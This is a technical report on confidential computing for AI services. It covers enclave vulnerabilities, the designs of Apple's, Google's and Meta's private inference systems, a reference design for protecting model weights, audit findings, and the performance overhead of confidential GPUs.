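The attacker needs physical access to the computer and must remove its flash chip. A longer PIN helps considerably, since trying every eight-digit BitLocker PIN takes about six years even with this attack, according to iXBT's *Откат чипа флеш-памяти сдвинул худший перебор 6-значного PIN BitLocker с 19 лет* (2026). AMD plans to release fixes between November 2026 and February 2027, while Winbond is still investigating and has given no date. Intel said the research showed no vulnerability in its components. Microsoft is raising the minimum length of a Windows Hello PIN to six digits.

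The study covered laptops, desktops and a mini-PC, so it doesn't show whether AI servers have the same weaknesses. Werling and colleagues also restored old data, not old firmware. A device maker could use the same counters to block old firmware, though they found no product that does. They warn that this protection could fail, because on chips from all three manufacturers they tested, the counter returns to zero after 4,294,967,295, which took four to six weeks of constant requests to reach. A device that relied on the counter to reject old firmware would then accept every earlier version again. In April 2025, the researchers asked JEDEC, which sets the standard, to address this, but it has not changed the specification.

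## Deployed systems: designs, audits and running costs

Apple, Google and Meta each run a service that sends private data from a phone to a large model in a data centre, and each company promises that it can't read the data. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI features too demanding for the phone. Google's Private AI Compute, from November 2025, does similar work for Pixel phones, such as summarizing voice recordings. Meta's Private Processing summarizes WhatsApp messages, which Meta normally cannot read because WhatsApp encrypts them on the sender's phone and decrypts them on the recipient's.

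### What each service is built on

Apple first built Private Cloud Compute entirely on its own chips, with the same kind of secure boot as an iPhone. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second version that runs the most demanding tasks on Google Cloud. This version uses Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still has to approve all the software. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

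Google's service uses AMD enclaves for the stages that run on ordinary processors. The model runs on Google's own AI chips (TPUs), on a platform whose protections Google describes as "comparable to a typical TEE". Meta combines AMD's SEV-SNP with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode.

| | Private Cloud Compute | Private AI Compute | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that users must trust | Apple chips; on Google Cloud, Intel, Nvidia and Google chips | AMD processors, Google TPUs | AMD processors, Nvidia GPUs |
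| Who checks the server's attestation | The user's device | A central service at Google | The WhatsApp app |
| What outsiders can inspect | Software images of production builds, some source code | Fingerprints of the server programs | Fingerprints in a log at Cloudflare; Meta planned to release the images |
| Who hides the user's internet address | An outside relay company | Cloudflare and Fastly | Fastly |
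| Checks on the machines | Imaging, tamper switches and an outside observer; on Google Cloud, a ledger of all hardware | Google designs and builds the TPUs | A public log of processor certificates |

Two of these services now depend on CPU enclaves that researchers have broken, and so does the front end of the third. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone. It includes the host's software, from the firmware to the operating system, in the trusted computing base and checks it too, although the usual aim is to leave that software out. This should hinder attacks like Fabricked, which start with altered firmware and an altered hypervisor. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple also requires roots of trust from at least two independent makers.

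### Public logs of released software

An attestation report contains a fingerprint of the server's software, which the phone compares with a list of acceptable fingerprints. If the company alone keeps that list, it can secretly approve a version that records everything. All three companies therefore publish fingerprints in a log that is meant to make later removals or changes detectable, so a secret version would either fail the phone's check or leave a public trace.

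A fingerprint alone does not show what the program does, but Apple lets outsiders inspect the software. It promised that it would publish the software images of every production build and that users' devices would send data only to software in the log (Willison (2024) quotes the promise). Researchers can start a release on a Mac, modify it and look for flaws (MacRumors, *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*, 2024). Apple plans to publish the software for the Google Cloud version too, and to give researchers in its bounty program access to live servers.

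Google's design requires more trust in the company than WhatsApp's does, because the phone relies on Google to check the server's attestation report, whereas the WhatsApp app checks the report itself. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security company NCC Group (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the phone encrypts its data with a fixed public key that belongs to Google. A key store at Google holds the private key and decrypts for a server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, Google's central task-management system, which issues the token after checking the server's attestation report. Google says it will let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

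### Requests that nobody can steer

In its original description of Private Cloud Compute, Apple required that an attacker who has broken into one server out of thousands be unable to get a particular person's requests sent to that server. Otherwise, the attacker could read that person's messages. Apple called this requirement non-targetability, and Meta has also adopted it.

Part of the solution is a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from the servers that read the request. The relay receives the address but cannot read the request.

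The company still has to know that a request comes from a genuine customer, but an ordinary login would reveal which one. Google solves this with a blind signature, which lets a server sign a token without seeing it. The phone picks a token m and a random number r, and disguises the token as m·r^e, where e is part of the server's public key. The server signs this by raising it to the power of its private key d, which gives m^d·r because (r^e)^d = r. The phone then divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on m.

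A toy key with e = 3, d = 7 and all arithmetic modulo 33 shows the steps:

```
token m = 4, random r = 2
phone sends      4 × 2^3 = 32
server returns   32^7 mod 33 = 32
phone divides    32 / 2 = 16
anyone checks    16^3 mod 33 = 4, which is the token
```

The signing server received only the number 32. When someone later presents token 4 with signature 16, the server can verify that it signed the token but can't identify whom it signed it for. Meta's tokens also use blinding.

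The relay cannot hide a user's identity if the request itself identifies the user, and it works only if the companies involved do not collude. NCC Group's reviewers assumed that Meta does not collude with Fastly or Cloudflare when they judged attacks on specific WhatsApp users infeasible.

### Inspecting the machines

Software checks can't rule out that someone has tampered with a server before it starts work. According to Apple's announcement, quoted in Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises*, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before it seals the server and activates a tamper switch. It inspects the server again at the data centre, where several Apple teams compare records while an outside observer watches. Arcium, which sells a rival technology, points out that users still have to trust the people who carry out the inspections.

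Apple can't seal Google's servers in the same way from the start, so it keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Like the software log, the ledger can only grow. It makes a substituted processor easier to detect, but does not rule out a device attached to the memory wiring.

### Protecting users and protecting weights

The companies behind all three services promise to protect users' data from the company that runs the model, but none promises the same for the model's weights. That promise would depend on checking the machine rather than the company's software.

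An enclave that protects users' messages also gives the model's weights some protection, because an administrator who can't read a running enclave's memory can't copy the weights from it either. But the company that trained the model normally has other copies in storage and on the machines its researchers use, and a thief would go after those instead. Meta also owns the servers and the software, so an enclave that stops Meta from reading users' messages does little to stop a determined Meta employee from copying the weights.

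### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers both kinds of protection. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and the document is a reference design with three components:

- The inference service is the enclave that decrypts the weights and the user's question and runs the model.
- Model provisioning is the procedure for encrypting a finished model and controlling the key.
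- The build environment is where programmers write the enclave's software and turn it into the file that the chip will measure.

The software in the enclave should be a general loader that contains no secrets, because anyone who gets the file can reverse-engineer it. This also lets the model owner, the cloud provider and the users inspect the code. They also need to know that the running program matches the code they read. The best way to check this is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source independently and gets an identical file.

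To provision a model, its owner uses a key management service, which works much like the key broker described earlier. It holds a second key that encrypts the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic look closely at where this service should run:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Convenient; often supports enclaves already | The provider, or a thief with the developer's administrator account, can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
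| The model owner's machine | The provider can't change the rules | The owner must build the service securely and check attestation reports correctly |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, since some enclaves have no permanent storage |

The first option is the riskiest against the attackers AI companies worry about most, because one edit to an access policy could undo the protection without any attack on the chip. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third option. For especially dangerous models, the developer could also connect the key service only when a server has to load the weights.

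Provisioning protects only the encrypted copy. A developer who trains the model outside an enclave also has a readable copy, which they have to destroy. The alternative is to do the training inside an enclave too. Stolen encrypted weights can also become readable if someone later breaks the encryption or obtains the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into two groups. Systemic risks come with the technology and include flaws in the processor or GPU, components altered before delivery, and breaks in the cryptography. The developer can install updates quickly and, at the highest security level, pay experts to search for unknown flaws, but remains exposed to whatever these measures miss. Introduced risks are the developer's own mistakes, such as leaving an enclave in debugging mode or writing a bug into the code that reads incoming data. One of the more dangerous mistakes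 is failing to withdraw an old enclave's access to the key, because an attacker can then start the old version, exploit its known flaw and request the weights.

The document describes a design without stating whether Anthropic uses it to serve Claude. Apple, Google and Meta also do not say in the documents discussed here that they protect their weights this way. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18 percent of organizations had confidential computing in production and another 57 percent were testing it. The survey covered many industries and uses, so it is weak evidence of whether leading AI developers keep their own weights in enclaves.

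### Two audits of Private Processing

Meta hired Trail of Bits and NCC Group to examine Private Processing before its launch. Most of the problems they found were developer mistakes.

Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, after 12 engineer-weeks of work for Trail of Bits. The reviewers had access to source code and running servers, and assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee.

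Two of the worst flaws involved data that the attestation report did not cover. The protected virtual machine read a settings file after the chip had taken its measurement. An insider could have used that file to load code that recorded every message, and the attestation report would still have looked correct. The measurement also left out the tables, supplied by the hypervisor, that list the virtual machine's devices, so a malicious hypervisor could have added a fake device with access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings to harmless values, and a new bootloader checks the tables against a measured fingerprint.

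Other flaws were in the checking:

- The app believed the version number that AMD's firmware reported about itself. Old firmware with a known flaw could simply have lied. The app now compares the number with AMD's signed certificate, which is the check that protects customers against Fabricked.
- Reports were not tied to a connection. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), someone who broke into an enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely on a fake server anywhere in the world. Each report now contains a random number from the user's app.
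- The servers did not check the GPUs' attestation reports at all. Meta added this check, but left looking up revoked GPUs for later.

By the final version of the report, Meta had resolved 16 of the issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all of them low-severity or informational. Two of the partly resolved issues were of high severity. The first was that a valid attestation report could come from any AMD machine, not only one of Meta's. Meta now records each processor's identity when it first joins the service and publishes a fingerprint of its certificate. This helps detect later substitutions but does not prove that the processor was untouched when it joined. The second was that outsiders cannot rebuild the server software from public source code, so they have to analyse the compiled program.

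Some of the eight remaining issues resemble attacks that researchers have demonstrated elsewhere. Tokenization may leak messages through the processor's cache, and encrypted traffic reveals the length of a reply. Meta responded that it would follow the research on the cache leak. It said that exploiting reply lengths would require a sophisticated attack and reveal very little about users, whom the attacker could not identify.

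NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing the same service. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16, left one open and accepted the risk of four. Both teams noticed that Meta handed out the public keys that phones use to encrypt their requests. If Meta gave one user a different key from everyone else, it could use that key to identify the user's requests despite the relay. Phones now get these keys from Fastly.

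The two teams did not always agree about which problems mattered. One of NCC Group's three most notable findings was that the log's approvals never expired, so an attacker could have kept running an old server image with known flaws. Trail of Bits listed the same issue as informational only. Approvals for server images now expire after three weeks. Trail of Bits' 28 issues do not include another of NCC Group's top three, unnecessary network connections through which a hypervisor could have extracted data.

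### What the auditors did not check

Neither team examined AMD's or Nvidia's firmware, or the systems at Fastly and Cloudflare. Trail of Bits also did not test physical attacks. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the public log identified Meta's processors, though they noted that AMD's and Nvidia's technologies have "imperfect track records". Both reports are dated August 26, 2025. Battering RAM became public five weeks later and TEE.fail four weeks after that. The two revived the dispute over whether physical attacks are in scope.

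An audit can also miss flaws within its scope. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* listed Private Processing among the systems affected by the diversion flaw, which can send a user's connection to a machine other than the one verified.

The code also keeps changing. Trail of Bits reviewed the service while Meta was still developing it, and rechecked only the parts relevant to the fixes. It recommended further reviews, including a review of the GPU checks once they were finished. A customer who reads that a service was "independently audited" should therefore ask which version was audited and when.

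### The review of Google's service and Google's reviews of chips

Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute between spring and autumn 2025, including 15 on the public report. They examined the overall design, the encrypted connections and the relay, but not the AMD-based platform or the phone apps.

The reviewers rated their most notable findings as low risk or hard to exploit. One was that an observer might be able to identify users by comparing the timing of requests on both sides of the relay. Google replied that the traffic of many users creates enough noise to prevent this in practice. The reviewers also found that a function in the connection software reported success if there was no successful attestation result to check. Such a result should not be missing in normal operation, but another bug could cause this, so they advised Google to make the function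 fail instead.

The reviewers had to rely on Google for some claims. They lacked the permissions to examine crash records themselves, so Google staff shared a screen, crashed three programs and showed that no copy of the memory appeared. The reviewers could not establish whether any other program handled users' data.

The auditors concluded, with unusual frankness for a report that Google paid for, that the design protects strongly against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose users' data. It could, for example, have Borg Prime approve altered software. The auditors consider this risk unavoidable because Google makes the TPUs, and computing on encrypted data is still far too slow to hide users' questions from the chips.

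Google has also reviewed other companies' chips, which audits of AI services leave out. In 2022, its researchers published a review of the firmware in AMD's secure processor, done with AMD's help. In 2023, they published a nine-month review of Intel's TDX, in which they considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten security flaws. Intel dealt with the flaws before the processors went on general sale.

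Reviews like these are valuable because few outsiders see such code, but they don't guarantee that it is secure. The AMD review covered third-generation EPYC server processors, and AMD released fixes for that generation after Fabricked.

### The cost in speed

Running a model in an enclave used to be slow mainly because the enclave was on the CPU. Confidential GPUs lose much less speed, but published figures for the loss range from almost nothing to more than a third.

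The first tests of how much confidential computing slows language models used Nvidia's H100 GPU. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, reported a performance loss below 7 percent for most typical queries on a single GPU. The loss approached zero for larger models and longer texts.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran more detailed tests for the company Confidential.ai. They ran each workload on one server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs, first with confidential computing on and then with it off. Nvidia has published its own figures for the later B300.

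| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 1 B200 | 34 to 39% lower throughput |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | 1 B200 | Median 1.2% lower, worst case 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 2,048-token replies | 8 B200s | About 3% lower |
| The same model, 256-token replies | 8 B200s | 14.4% lower |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 13% more time |
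| The same training with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% more time |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Nvidia's own test | B300 server | 1.0 to 7.5% lower |

Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal speed, but in the slowest of its published tests the model ran at 92.5%. Its table of results omits the wait for the first token, which Nvidia says it also measured.

### Where the time goes

The GPU's calculations take about as long as before. The extra time comes from sending work to the GPU and moving data in and out of it.

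The CPU sends the GPU a stream of small tasks, and in confidential mode each one has to pass through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured about 3.5 microseconds per task without confidential computing and 15.7 with it, a difference of roughly 12. In one of their tests, a model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 tasks to produce the next token for eight users at once:

185 tasks × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

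The delay made the step, which normally took 4.5 milliseconds, about 50 percent longer. If the GPU had enough work for a 15-millisecond step, the same delay would add only 15 percent, so the relative slowdown is greatest for small units of work.

Programmers can avoid most of the delay that confidential computing adds by recording the list of tasks and sending them all at once. In a simplified test with 181 tasks per step, confidential computing lengthened the step by 140 percent when the CPU sent the tasks one by one and by 4 percent when it sent them together.

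The losses of 34 to 39 percent in the table have a different cause. Serving software normally lets the GPU start on the next token while it copies the last one back to the CPU. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for each copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Moving the copying to a separate thread removes most of the loss. Developers have begun to add this to common serving software, but a customer who installs an older version may conclude that confidential computing reduces capacity by a third.

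Encrypting the links between GPUs adds a third source of overhead. Asad and Grunseid report a bandwidth loss of about 10 percent when GPUs combine their results, although the speeds they list (156 gigabytes a second instead of 185) imply 16 percent. Larger batches do not reduce the relative overhead, because they also send more data. On eight GPUs, the loss was close to zero with up to eight simultaneous requests and about 5 percent with 64 or more.

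Short replies have a higher relative overhead for the same reason. The GPUs exchange much more data while reading the prompt than while writing each token, so a long reply spreads the initial overhead over more tokens. The differences are approximate because most tests ran only once. For the same setting of MiniMax-M2.7, two single runs gave losses of 4.8 and 1.1 percent, and two sets of five repeats gave 3.6 and 2.8 percent.

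These percentages do not include the extra time needed to load a model. In one test, copying data from the CPU to a GPU was about 15 times slower, at 3.5 gigabytes a second. If nothing else limited the speed, loading a 140-gigabyte model onto one GPU would take 40 seconds instead of three. This delay matters for a server that often switches models, but hardly affects one that keeps the same model loaded for weeks.

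### Very large models and training

Asad and Grunseid ran all their tests on one machine. The largest AI services often spread a model over several machines, or use some to process prompts and others to generate replies. Both arrangements need fast connections between GPUs in different servers. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through both servers' CPUs and the slow encrypted channel. None of the work discussed here reports how much this slows such a service, and Forough and colleagues list the performance of confidential GPUs at the scale of large language models as an open problem.

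The gap is wider for training. Companies train their leading models on many thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results. Asad and Grunseid measured their 10 to 24 percent loss on only eight GPUs, joined by the fastest links available, and the loss on a large cluster could be much higher. TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines, should eventually let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly again, but the processor, GPU, network card and their drivers must all support it. Asad and Grunseid also did not time attestation or the startup of a confidential virtual machine, both of which a large training run would have to repeat on every server after a restart.
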